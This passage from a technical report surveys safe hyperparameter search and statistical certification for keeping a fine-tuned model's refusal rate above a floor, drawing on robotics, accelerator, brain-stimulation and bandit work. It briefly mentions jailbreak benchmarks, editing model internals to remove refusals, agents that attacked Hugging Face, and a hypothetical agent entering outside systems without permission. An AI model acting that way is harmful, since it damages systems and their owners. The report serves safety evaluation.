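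The noise can now include frequent extreme errors, and it can be larger for some configurations than for others. The method still needs the function norm, a noise model that resembles the real noise, and a safe seed. In a test with extreme errors that grew with the input, the standard bounds led to violations and the new ones did not. The comparison favoured the new method, because the standard bounds assumed a noise level of 0.00001, far below the real level over most of the range. Another test tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation, but it assumed normally distributed noise.

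*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, by members of the same team, needs neither a function norm nor a slope limit. The user supplies a program that generates random safety functions, which can contain sudden jumps. After each trial, the method draws functions that fit the results so far and takes their lowest and highest values at each configuration as its bounds. In an example with 1,000 candidate configurations, the basic method needed 21,338 random functions and a refined version 1,877.

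The guarantee now requires the true safety function to come from the same distribution as the ones the generator simulates. If the company's generator never produced a sudden collapse in refusals, the bounds would not allow for one. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong generator to future work.

Its guarantee also covers each trial separately. The experiments allowed each trial a 10% chance of failure. At that rate, 20 independent trials would have only a 12% chance of containing no violation. However, the method tuned a real Furuta pendulum, a device that balances a rod on a rotating arm, for 20 trials without a violation, and it had none in 30 trials on an artificial function. For functions with jumps, the paper shows only that the bounds contain one example function, and it does not run a safe search on one.

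### Evolutionary search with and without a violation budget

Violation avoidance is a much simpler safety rule that needs no surrogate model. An evolutionary algorithm using it discards a new configuration if the nearest one already tried was unsafe. In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) compared this method with SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, each with and without a slope limit, and with an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety. They tested the methods on two artificial functions with two inputs each. Each search had 100 trials and was repeated 20 times.

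One function has four peaks, and at the higher of two minimum safe values, each peak is a separate safe region. When the searches started from ten seeds around two of the lower peaks and violations were unlimited, both evolutionary algorithms found better points than the Gaussian-process methods. The evolutionary algorithms could jump across the unsafe gaps, but they had more violations than most of the other methods.

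When no violations were allowed, the first one ended the search. Violation avoidance did extremely badly on this function because its first violation came early. The Gaussian-process methods without a slope limit did best. On the other function, which has a single peak, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB with a slope limit converged efficiently.

The same two methods barely improved on their seeds when tested on the function with four peaks. The researchers had set the slope limit to the steepest slope anywhere in the search space, which was near the edges, far from the safe regions. So a slope limit can be correct but much too cautious where the search takes place.

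These results suggest that evolutionary search is worth considering when a company can tolerate violations and expects several separate safe regions. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez tested only zero and unlimited violation allowances, so their results don't show how many violations a company would have to allow.

### Which assumptions training runs strain

None of the experiments above tuned the hyperparameters of a machine learning model. Any conclusion about training runs is therefore partly inferred from how the assumptions work and from fine-tuning studies done for other purposes.

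**Sudden divergence.** Suppose training breaks down at a certain learning rate, so that refusals fall from 70% to zero when the rate rises by 1%. A slope limit that allowed for this would be about 16,000 points per decade, and the first step from B would then raise the learning rate by only 0.06%.

The company doesn't have to allow for every cliff, though. A search that keeps refusals above 90% stops before 6e-5, so a cliff at 3e-4 can't affect it. The danger is a cliff where refusals are still above that floor. Even then, a model whose training has broken down completely will probably produce nonsense that is little use to a criminal, although the training run is wasted.

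It would be worse if a model stopped refusing but remained capable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues' test with random noise in the weights suggests this can happen. But they didn't vary any hyperparameters in that test, so it doesn't show how steeply refusals fall as the learning rate rises.

**Random seeds.** A random seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data, and is unrelated to the seed set. The theorems treat s(x) as a fixed number that the company measures with some error. But training the same configuration with a different random seed produces a different model, which may have a different true refusal rate.

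Suppose a configuration's models refuse 91% of harmful prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between random seeds. About 31% of those models would be below the floor, even though the average is above it. A larger safety test wouldn't help, because the models themselves differ. To keep 99% of its models above the floor, the company would need an average of at least 94.7%. B would just qualify and C would not. Simulated noise could represent variation that grows with the learning rate, but the guarantee would still apply only to the average.

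A slope limit requires a distance between configurations, but there is no natural distance between the options of a categorical setting such as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Some settings are also conditional, meaning they exist only if the company has chosen a particular option. For example, the size of LoRA's added weights doesn't apply if the company adjusts all of the model's weights directly.

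The company could make up a distance between the options, but it would be as arbitrary as a guessed norm. With B's margin of 4 points and a slope limit of 50, the search could not reach any option more than 0.08 away. Running a separate search for each option avoids the problem, but each search needs its own safe seed, and a learning rate safe for full fine-tuning may not be safe for LoRA.

**Many dimensions.** Fiedler and colleagues describe SafeOpt and similar algorithms as impractical for more than about three continuous settings, because the list of candidates is too long. Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, uses LoSBO's safety rule without a list. It treats configurations within a distance of (y − E − h)/L from each trial as safe, and a standard optimiser searches these regions for the highest upper bound on the objective. They compared it with random search on artificial functions with two,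 six and ten inputs.

This solves the computing problem, but each trial still justifies treating only a small part of a large space as safe. If every hyperparameter runs from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 covers 20% of the space with one hyperparameter and about 0.05% with four.

SafeOpt, LoSBO, SAFE-BOCP and both simulation methods start from a seed configuration that is known to be safe. A model that was already unsafe before fine-tuning, like the Mistral model in *DataRx*, may have no such configuration.

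Even a starting model that meets the floor doesn't necessarily provide a seed. Leaving the model unchanged corresponds to a learning rate of zero, which is infinitely far from every other rate on a logarithmic scale, so the company would have to train at a very low rate and trust that the result was safe. If it has no configuration it trusts, it can look for one with a constrained search like Gelbart and colleagues', but that search may train unsafe models before it finds a safe one.

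## Measuring and certifying a trained model's safety

If the company trains a model at a very low learning rate, it can test the model's safety instead of assuming it. The kernel, the slope limit and the function norm matter only when an algorithm has to predict the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet. For a trained model, how far the measured refusal rate may be from the true one depends mainly on the number of test prompts.

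A guarantee about a trained model can therefore rest on much weaker assumptions than SafeOpt's. It comes too late to prevent a violation during the search, but it is enough for offline fine-tuning.

### Why the best measured score is too high

Suppose a search trains 20 models, each of which truly refuses 89% of harmful prompts, one point below the 90% floor. On a test of 520 prompts, each model has about a 25% chance of scoring 90% or more by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model does so is over 99%, and the best of the 20 will score about 91.6% on average. The company would release that model believing it exceeded the floor by more than a point.

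Statisticians call this selection bias. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one selects for good luck as well as safety, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. It is smaller when all the models answer the same prompts, because they then share some of their luck. The company's rule of taking the most accurate model above the floor has the same problem. Accuracy rises as refusals fall, so the rule favours models close to the floor, including any that scored above it only by luck.

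*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) defines a way to measure this effect for accuracy. It compares the test accuracy of two configurations, one chosen on the test set and the other on separate validation data. The difference is the advantage gained by choosing on the test set.

Testing the chosen model again on fresh prompts gives an unbiased score. But if the model fails, the company will want to test its second choice on those same prompts, then its third, which would reintroduce selection bias.

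### Learn-then-test

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, set out a method that allows for this. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under the name learn-then-test. It treats every candidate as unsafe until the data show otherwise:

1. Fix the list of candidates. Any search method can supply it.
2. For each candidate, state a null hypothesis, which is that its true risk is above a limit α. For the company, the risk is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely, and α is 10%.
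3. Test the candidates on data that played no part in training or in the search, and calculate a p-value for each.
4. Certify the candidates whose p-values are low enough, after correcting for the number of candidates.
5. Choose any certified candidate, for example the most accurate.

A p-value measures how surprising the results would be if the null hypothesis were true. For an unsafe model, the probability of a p-value of u or less must be at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. For example, an unsafe model must have at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less.

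One way to calculate it uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n answers are independent and each has a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that their average loss falls t or more below the true risk is at most exp(−2nt²). This gives

p = exp(−2n(α − r)²)

where r is the measured risk. If r is at or above α, p is 1.

The correction is needed because the chance of error grows with the number of models tested. If the company tested five unsafe models and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 23%, assuming independence. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each model must have a p-value of 0.01 or less to pass. The five chances of error then add up to at most 5%, which limits the chance that any unsafe model passes to 5%, even when the errors are related, as they will be if all the models answer the same prompts.

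The monograph covers settings applied after training, such as a model's temperature, the threshold of a safety filter or the numerical precision of the weights, because retraining a very large model for every candidate setting is too expensive. A learning rate is set before training, so using the method on the company's search is a small extension. Once the five models have been trained, they are fixed systems, and the same mathematics applies to choosing among them. One of the monograph's experiments already applies the method to classifiers trained at different regularisation strengths.

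### Certifying the five models

Suppose the company collects 1,000 new harmful prompts, independent of each other and of everything it used in the search. Each model responds to all of them, and its refusal rate is the same as before.

| Model | Task accuracy (%) | Unsafe answers out of 1,000 | Hoeffding p-value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 20 | 0.000003 | Yes |
| B | 66 | 50 | 0.0067 | Yes |
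| C | 71 | 90 | 0.82 | No |
| D | 74 | 160 | 1 | No |
| E | 75 | 300 | 1 | No |

B passes and C fails, so the company releases B, which is five points less accurate than C. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying any model whose true rate of unsafe answers is above 10%.

C's failure doesn't show that C is unsafe. It gave fewer unsafe answers than the limit allows, but it failed because a model with a true rate of unsafe answers slightly above 10% could easily have done the same.

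Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative here, because it applies to any loss between 0 and 1, including a graded harm rating, and so must allow for losses that vary as much as coin tosses. When each answer is simply safe or unsafe, the company can use the exact binomial test, which calculates the chance of seeing this few or fewer unsafe answers if the true rate were 10%. For C, that chance is about 0.16, still far above 0.01. The choice of test would matter for a model between B and C, since the company could certify a model with up to 52 unsafe answers using Hoeffding's inequality and up to about 78 using the binomial test.

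C might pass if it were tested on more prompts. If its measured rate stayed at 9%, it would need about 4,900 prompts by a normal approximation to the binomial test, or about 23,000 by Hoeffding. But the measured rate varies from sample to sample. If C's true rate is 9%, a test with 4,900 prompts would certify it only about half the time, and a 90% chance of certification would take about 11,300. Answering that many prompts takes little compute compared with training a model, but finding them is harder, because AdvBench has only 520 and reworded copies of the same requests aren't independent.

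The company could also use its knowledge of which models are likely to be safe. In fixed sequence testing, it decides on an order in advance, tests each model at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe model only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the company tests the models from the lowest learning rate to the highest, A and B pass and C still fails, but C would now need only about 2,400 prompts by the normal approximation. If C came first, its failure would end the procedure and the company would have no certified model.

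### When certification can only say no

Certification changed the company's choice because accuracy and refusals are separate scores. When the same measurement is both the objective and the safety score, certification can't replace the chosen candidate with another. The candidate with the lowest measured risk also has the lowest p-value, so if any candidate passes, the one that would be chosen without certification passes too.

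In one of the monograph's experiments, Farzaneh and Simeone trained 12 versions of a simple classifier for images of clothing. They required an error rate of at most 20%, with at most a 20% chance of exceeding that limit. Over 100 random splits of the data, ordinary tuning, which chooses the version with the lowest measured error, broke the limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for learn-then-test. But learn-then-test also chose the version with the lowest measured error among those it certified. If both methods used the same data, the difference must come from runs in which nothing was certified, which would be at least half of all runs. The 53% is also hard to reconcile with the one run described in detail, which used 10,000 images. In that run, the best versions had an error rate of about 16%, and ordinary tuning would have made the same safe choice. The experiment supports the principle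 behind learn-then-test, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

### Testing until there is enough evidence

After C fails, the guarantee would no longer hold if the company added another 1,000 prompts, recalculated the p-value and continued until C passed, because each recalculation gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea with a roulette wheel: a gambler who can make money on average by playing has shown that the wheel isn't fair. Here the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a model is safe. After each answer,

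new wealth = old wealth × (1 + μ(α − loss))

where the loss is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and μ is the size of the bet. With α at 0.1 and μ at 0.5, a safe answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and an unsafe answer multiplies it by 0.55. For a model with a true rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. For a less safe model, the average is below 1.

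Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth for an unsafe model has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the company checks. A total error of 5% split across five candidates allows 1% for each, so the company certifies a model when its wealth reaches 100. It can stop testing as soon as a model reaches that level, or add prompts for as long as it likes.

If the model gave unsafe answers at a steady rate of 5%, B would reach 100 after about 280 prompts, compared with about 920 for Hoeffding. An exact binomial test would need only about 200 prompts, but the company would have to fix the number of prompts in advance.

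With a bet of μ = 0.5, the wealth for C would tend to shrink even if C's true rate were 9%, which meets the limit. With a bet of 0.11, the wealth would grow, but it would take about 8,000 prompts to reach 100. Nobody knows the best bet beforehand, so practical methods adjust it using the results so far. A poor bet wastes prompts but doesn't make the certificate less reliable.

Adaptive learn-then-test also chooses which candidate to test next, usually the uncertified candidate with the most wealth and otherwise one at random. Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on 20 settings of a program that schedules data transmissions in a wireless network. The average delay for high-priority traffic had to be at most 10 milliseconds. Each of up to 2,000 rounds tested one setting in one simulated episode, and the results are averages over 200 runs.

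With the Bonferroni correction, the version that picked at random a quarter of the time needed about 335 rounds to find half as many reliable settings as purely random testing had found by the end. It needed about 150 under a looser rule, which limits the average share of unreliable settings among the certified ones to 10%. The monograph compares the 150 rounds with 2,000 for random testing, but this overstates the gain, since random testing must have found half of its final total before the last round.

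The looser rule suits a company that wants a shortlist. It is less suitable for choosing a single model to release, because that model may be one of the unreliable ones. Adaptive testing would save little if the company counts refusals automatically, since training the five models costs far more than testing them. It would be more useful if human experts had to judge every answer.

### New random seeds, new prompts and rare failures

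B's certificate applies to one set of weights, so it doesn't cover a model retrained at the same learning rate with a different random seed. Certifying the learning rate would mean treating each training run as a single observation. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the models trained at that rate meet the floor, the company would have to train 29 models and find all of them safe. Testing each new model before release is usually much cheaper.

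The certificate also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The Llama-2 model that Kim and colleagues tuned on the Dolly data gave unsafe answers to 4.62% of AdvBench prompts, but to 48.85% of prompts from WildJailbreak, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get round its safety training. Differences in how the researchers judged the answers may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. On a third set, RealToxicityPrompts, the tuned model was slightly worse than the standard one (6.37% against 5.66%), and testing on more AdvBench prompts would not have revealed either problem.

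An average can also hide rare but severe failures. B's 50 unsafe answers might be 50 insults, or 49 insults and working instructions for a weapon, and the certificate would be the same. Farzaneh and Simeone extend learn-then-test to quantiles, which describe the worse end of the results. In the wireless network, a setting certified for an average delay of 10 milliseconds exceeded that delay for more than a tenth of the packets, while a setting certified on the 90th percentile did not. But a limit on the 90th percentile does not constrain the worst tenth of results, so it gives little protection against a severe failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

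The company could set a separate, much lower limit for severe answers. If none of B's 1,000 answers were severe, it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.3%. A model serving customers could still give four severe answers a week at the 200 harmful requests a day assumed earlier. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 prompts with no severe answers.

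### When the score misses the harm

All of these calculations assume that each answer is labelled correctly, but refusals are usually counted by keyword matching, which is crude. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work a list of 37 refusal phrases, including "I cannot", "Sorry", "is not" and "never". An answer that explains a crime step by step therefore counts as a refusal if it includes a warning such as "never do this alone".

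Wan and colleagues compared eight automatic evaluators on the same answers. They attacked two Llama models with AdvBench's 520 prompts, adding strings of text designed to make the models comply, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. She judged 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's to be harmful. Keyword matching gave 6.7% and 6.3%. It missed 7 of the 48 answers she considered harmful and wrongly counted 27 others as harmful.

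In this test, keyword matching overcounted unsafe answers, but it may undercount them when a model is less safe. The team also edited the models' internals to remove their tendency to refuse. Keyword matching then classed 76.5% and 83.1% of the answers as unsafe, while six of the other seven evaluators gave higher figures for both models, up to 97.1%. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the true rates are unknown. But if keyword matching overcounts for safe models and undercounts for unsafe ones, it understates the difference between configurations.

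The choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison. The hand labels showed little difference between the two attacked models. One classifier found harmful answers to 4.4% of prompts for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. A search guided by one of these tools could move towards configurations that score poorly on the other. The hand labels are also limited, since they come from one person applying one definition of harm.

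Other keyword scores can fail more badly. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes one based on harmful words instead of refusals. A proper refusal scored 30 because it contained "harmful", "illegal" and "address", while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words would score 0.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *INSEP* (2026), a keyword program and a model judge agreed on 88% of 500 harmful prompts for one model and 65% for another. When the researchers checked the disagreements for the first model by hand, the judge was wrong in 37 cases. In one, it had recorded a guide to stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations as a refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect successful attacks also reported them for 61% to 70% of harmless prompts, because it was detecting whether the model had answered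 at all. Testing a judge on harmless prompts is an easy way to find this fault.

A hyperparameter search makes such faults more serious because it selects configurations that score well, including any whose harmful answers happen to contain a refusal phrase. Fresh prompts remove the luck from a score but don't correct this error. Kim and colleagues' tuning improved the keyword count more than the judge's harm rating, although the two aren't directly comparable because one counts answers and the other grades them.

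The company can correct an automatic score with a smaller number of human labels. Farzaneh and Simeone describe methods that do this while keeping the guarantee. The basic estimate is

corrected rate = automatic rate on all answers + (human rate − automatic rate) on the labelled answers

Suppose keyword matching classifies 9% of 10,000 answers from C as unsafe, and human labels for about 1,000 of them show a net overcount of 1.9 percentage points, the same as in Wan and colleagues' test. The corrected rate is 7.1%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so C is well within the limit. If keyword matching had undercounted by the same amount, the rate would be 10.9% and C would fail. The human labels therefore have to be for C's own answers, since an evaluator that overcounts for one model may undercount for another.

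## Safe exploration in robotics, medicine and reinforcement learning

An engineer who picks the wrong safety score for a flying robot may lose the robot, whereas a company that has miscounted refusals can relabel the answers. Berkenkamp and colleagues had a serious crash while tuning a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. They had defined safety as a minimum level of performance, which they measured by how closely the drone kept to its target position. Aggressive settings do well on that measure but also amplify sensor noise, and the search moved towards them until the drone crashed.

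Most practical experience with safe search comes from work with machines and patients. How much of it applies to a training run depends on what a trial involves, who could be harmed, whether the harm can be undone, how soon the danger becomes apparent, and where the first safe configuration comes from.

### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre sideways. The search adjusted two numbers in the controller, the program that turns position errors into steering commands. The first safe configuration flew stably but badly. Danger becomes apparent within seconds, and a crash would mostly damage the drone, possibly beyond repair.

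An earlier experiment with a simpler controller had gone well, even though it too used performance as the only safety score. The search range deliberately included settings that were certain to crash the drone. In 30 flights the search tried none that fell below the floor, and it found a controller that was faster and smoother than the original. The earlier experiment went better because its performance measure also penalised fast movement and strong steering commands, so a setting that made the drone jerky would score badly.

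After the crash, the researchers limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that swings back and forth around its target rotates quickly. The limit was tight, since the manoeuvre is hard to perform below 0.4. The search then stayed within the limit and improved the controller by adding damping instead of making it more aggressive. This worked because the engineers knew of a measurable warning sign that comes before a crash. Nobody has identified an equally good sign that a model is about to stop refusing harmful requests, and in Kim, Kwak and colleagues' test with random noise, the model's usefulness was a poor warning sign.

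The team then had the drone fly in circles and gradually raised the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second. At each step, the search used data from slower flights to find a speed for which a safe setting was already known. The aggressive settings that worked best at 1 metre per second became unsafe at higher speeds, where gentler settings worked best. Similarly, when a company tunes a small model before a large one, the small model's best learning rate may be unsafe for the large one, so it is a better guide to where to start the search than to the final setting.

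### Tuning a particle accelerator

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes work on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One accelerates a powerful beam of protons. Magnets keep the beam together, and stray particles hit the equipment and can damage it. A trial consists of setting new magnet strengths, waiting for the machine to settle and measuring the beam losses.

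Danger shows up almost immediately in 224 signals, including beam losses and temperatures. If any signal passes its limit, a protection system automatically stops the beam. A bad trial therefore usually causes a delay, because restarting the machine is slow, and only occasionally damages hardware. The operators' current settings serve as the first safe configuration.

SafeOpt's list of candidates would be impossibly long for 16 magnets, so the researchers searched along lines. Each round starts with 32 trials close to the current best setting, twice the number of magnets. The method uses these to predict the direction of greatest improvement, then makes ten more trials along that line, for a total of 42. The preferred version also limits each step to 10% of the allowed range. It accepts a setting only if the upper confidence bound on every constrained signal stays below its limit by a margin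 that the user chooses.

In tests at about 5% of the normal beam current, with five magnets and 224 constraints, the safe methods all reduced the losses to about the same level without stopping the beam. Two methods that ignored the constraints stopped the beam, one after 12 trials and the other after 19. A third such method, the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, reduced the losses just as far and exceeded only a warning limit. Without the step limit, the search took about one and a half times as long, because the machine needs longer to settle after a big change.

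The paper's summary mentions up to 16 parameters and 224 constraints, but none of the runs it describes used 16 magnets with 224 separate constraints. For the full-current run with 16 magnets, the researchers merged the signals into a single constraint, the worst of the 224, and set no safety margin. The preferred version completed this run twice without interruption. Another safe version, which changed one magnet at a time, stopped the beam after 110 trials.

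Merging the signals may have been part of the problem. Each signal may change smoothly, but their combined curve has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another as the worst, and the surrogate model is designed for smooth curves. The researchers also suspect measurement noise on a signal close to its limit. A company could have the same problem if it combined refusals, privacy and honesty into one "worst score" to avoid modelling three separately.

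Two of the precautions Kirschner and colleagues took would be easy to copy. Where a signal had a warning limit below the limit that stops the beam, they used the warning limit as the constraint, so a small violation had no consequences. They also displayed the predicted safe range during the search so that people who knew the machine could object. If the range looked too wide, they could shorten the kernel's length scale. Kirschner and colleagues still caution that no method can guarantee safety if the system behaves in a way the algorithm does not account for.

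### What engineers do about crashes

Only a minority of studies use safe search, even on hardware. Of the 110 hardware papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 used Bayesian optimisation with no extensions. Sixteen used safe exploration, ten handled unknown constraints and five dealt explicitly with crashes, with some papers in more than one group. The review also found that methods in the literature are more advanced than those used outside the laboratory.

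Despite these figures, the other engineers may have been careful. An engineer can restrict the search to a range known to be harmless, and operators or automatic systems can stop an experiment that looks dangerous. But stopping an experiment makes the search harder, because the trial then returns no score. For example, when the accelerator's protection system cut the beam, the machine had not yet recorded how far the signal was over its limit.

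The review calls this a crash constraint. A diverging training run is another example. The goal is to find the best configuration among those whose probability of completing a trial is above a chosen level.

The simplest remedy is to record a fixed bad score for every crash, but this can create the same sort of cliff as a very large penalty weight. A gentler method replaces the missing result with a pessimistic prediction. If E's training had diverged, for example, the company could have recorded 59.5%, the lower confidence bound on E's accuracy before the trial. That is low enough to steer the search elsewhere and close enough to the other results to keep the curve smooth. Other methods train a separate classifier to predict crashes, or use a surrogate model that can learn from both scores and failures.

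All of these methods learn from crashes that have already happened. That is acceptable when a training run fails on the company's own machines, but not in brain stimulation, where a failure could harm the patient.

### Tuning brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, electrodes implanted in the brain deliver small electrical pulses, which can reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The settings have to help each patient without causing side effects. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) automated the search for such settings in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*. A smartwatch measured the patient's tremor, and a program used Bayesian optimisation to choose and apply the next setting.

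They tested the system on 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, another movement disorder. When the limits of the safe range were fixed in advance, the search needed 15.1 settings on average. When the algorithm had to find the limits itself, it needed 17.7, and the number varied much more between patients. Finding the limits therefore added fewer than three trials on average, which is small compared with the 300 to 400 trials in the spinal cord test of StageOpt, although that test aimed to map the whole safe region. The best automated settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' existing clinical ones, but with 15 patients, the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

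In neuromodulation, a badly chosen setting can harm the patient, and lowering the current does not always undo the harm. Slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, according to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (2025). Sensitivity also differs between patients, so a simple upper limit on each setting does not describe the safe region well. In the paper's simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation performed poorly when the treatment had only a small effect, as most treatments in neurology and psychiatry do. It also spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, which correspond to the highest and lowest learning rates in a hyperparameter search. These may be the most dangerous settings to try in a patient.

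Tremor is also unusually easy to track, because a watch can measure it. Stimulation for mental health disorders is harder to tune. In *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) describe how weeks pass between changes of setting, which are guided by patients' noisy reports of how they feel. They propose measuring the brain circuit's response instead, which might make it possible to test each setting within seconds or minutes. However, the faster measurement could miss something the patient would have reported, just as a keyword count can miss a harmful answer.

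### Constraints on a whole path

In the examples so far, the search picks one configuration, runs a trial and picks again. A reinforcement learning agent makes many choices within a single attempt at a task, and each choice changes what it can do next. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

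A constrained Markov decision process gives every step a reward r and a separate cost c. The task is then to find the policy that gives

the highest E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, d is the limit on cost, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later steps count.

A limit on the average cost over paths is a much weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 for each outside computer system it enters without permission, the limit is 0.01 per task and γ is 1. One policy enters one system in every hundredth task. Another enters none in 99,999 tasks out of 100,000 and 1,000 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of exactly 0.01 per task, so both meet the constraint.

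A common way to solve such a problem is to train the agent on reward minus λ times cost and to adjust λ along the way:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. While the agent's average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty grows. This avoids having to guess a penalty weight in advance, which was the problem with penalties in the company's search. The formula is almost the same as the running tally of violations that some safe search methods keep, and it shares their weakness: λ rises only after the agent's cost has exceeded the limit. Policies used during training may therefore break the limit even if the final policy meets it. Some methods also forbid large changes to the policy, but Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee holds only in expectation.

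Other researchers study where an action can lead. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) describe two conditions that a safe state must meet in addition to the one on its safety score. The agent must be able to reach the state through safe states, and must then be able to return, again through safe states, to a set already known to be safe. They call the second condition returnability.

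A safe exploration algorithm needs to check returnability, which is whether a robot can get back from a place, as well as whether the place itself is safe. Suppose a warehouse robot is at the top of a steep ramp and its motor is too weak to climb back up to the charger. Every spot on the ramp and on the floor below is harmless, so an algorithm that checked only each spot's safety score would let the robot roll down, and its battery would run out at the bottom. An algorithm that also checks returnability keeps the robot at the top until it has found another way back.

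Choosing a learning rate is different because the company can train A the day after training E, and E's poor result doesn't make A less safe. Tuning the accelerator falls between choosing a learning rate and controlling the robot. Operators can return to any earlier setting, but a large jump may make the beam unstable during the change.

When an agent acts during training, both its weights and the outside world change. A developer who saves copies of the weights can restore them later, but this does not unsend the agent's messages or recover the files it deleted. For example, restoring the weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have undone the effects of the attack.

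### Keeping up with a baseline

A company that tunes a service while customers are using it may be able to tolerate a few bad trials, provided that customers as a whole are not much worse off than they would have been without tuning. Stenger and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring an optimiser's shortfall. Simple regret is how far the final choice falls short of the best possible one. Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls of all the trials, and it is the relevant measure for tuning in production. If E's 75% is the best achievable accuracy, the company's five trials have a cumulative regret of 14 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 28 percentage points. If each model had served 100,000 requests, customers would have received 28,000 more wrong answers than if E had served them all.

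Conservative bandits put a limit on such losses. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. In the conservative version, one option is a baseline with a known average reward μ₀, and the total reward must never fall below a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned:

μ(x₁) + … + μ(x_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀, for every t

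Here μ(x) is the average reward of option x, and α is the share the user is willing to risk. Because the other averages are unknown, the algorithm uses lower confidence bounds for them. It tries a new option only if the total would stay high enough in the worst plausible case, and otherwise it repeats the baseline.

Suppose B is serving customers with 66% accuracy, and the company sets α at 5%. Average daily accuracy must then stay at or above 62.7%, so each day with B earns 3.3 points of credit. If the company knows nothing about a new model and has to allow for 0% accuracy, it must run B for 19 days before it can run the new model for one. If an offline test has shown that the new model's accuracy is at least 50%, four days are enough. The company can also start using the new model on the first day if it sends only 1% of requests to it, because the worst possible loss is then 0.66 points,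 which is within the 3.3 allowed.

This method suits tuning a live service better than SafeOpt does, because the version already running serves as the first safe configuration and the method needs no slope limit. But good trials can offset bad ones, as they can with a floor on the average safety score. After a year of B, the rule would let the company serve customers for 19 days in a row with a model that got everything wrong. A company could sensibly apply the rule to accuracy and keep a separate floor for refusals in every trial.

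*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) deals with search engines and recommendation systems, where trying out a poor ranking may spoil a user's experience. Its algorithm also starts from the ranking system already in production, which does not harm users.

Engineers can sometimes use logs from an existing system to estimate how a replacement would perform before anyone uses it. If the old system showed a ranking 10% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, each logged result for that ranking counts three times. This works only for rankings that the old system sometimes chose. The method also works poorly for chat models, because two models can give the same long answer with probabilities that differ by a factor of millions, and a handful of answers would then dominate the estimate.

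The Paul Scherrer Institute's other machine, an X-ray laser called SwissFEL, is also a live service. Scientists book it for experiments and want bright, steady pulses. Operators sometimes tune it while an experiment is running. Kirschner and colleagues tuned target positions for the electron beam (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 24 in another). Beam losses had to stay low because they can gradually demagnetise the laser's magnets.

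Three methods reached similar pulse energies, but without a step limit the energy often dropped sharply during the search because the method jumped to distant settings. The researchers therefore prefer the step-limited version for tuning during users' experiments. They observed no losses in these runs, so the comparison provides little evidence about safety, though it does show differences in the quality of service during tuning.

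### What carries over to training runs

| Setting | One trial | Who bears the harm | Can anyone undo it? | When the danger shows | First safe configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | A five-second flight | The drone and anyone nearby | Sometimes, by repair | Within seconds | A stable but poor controller |
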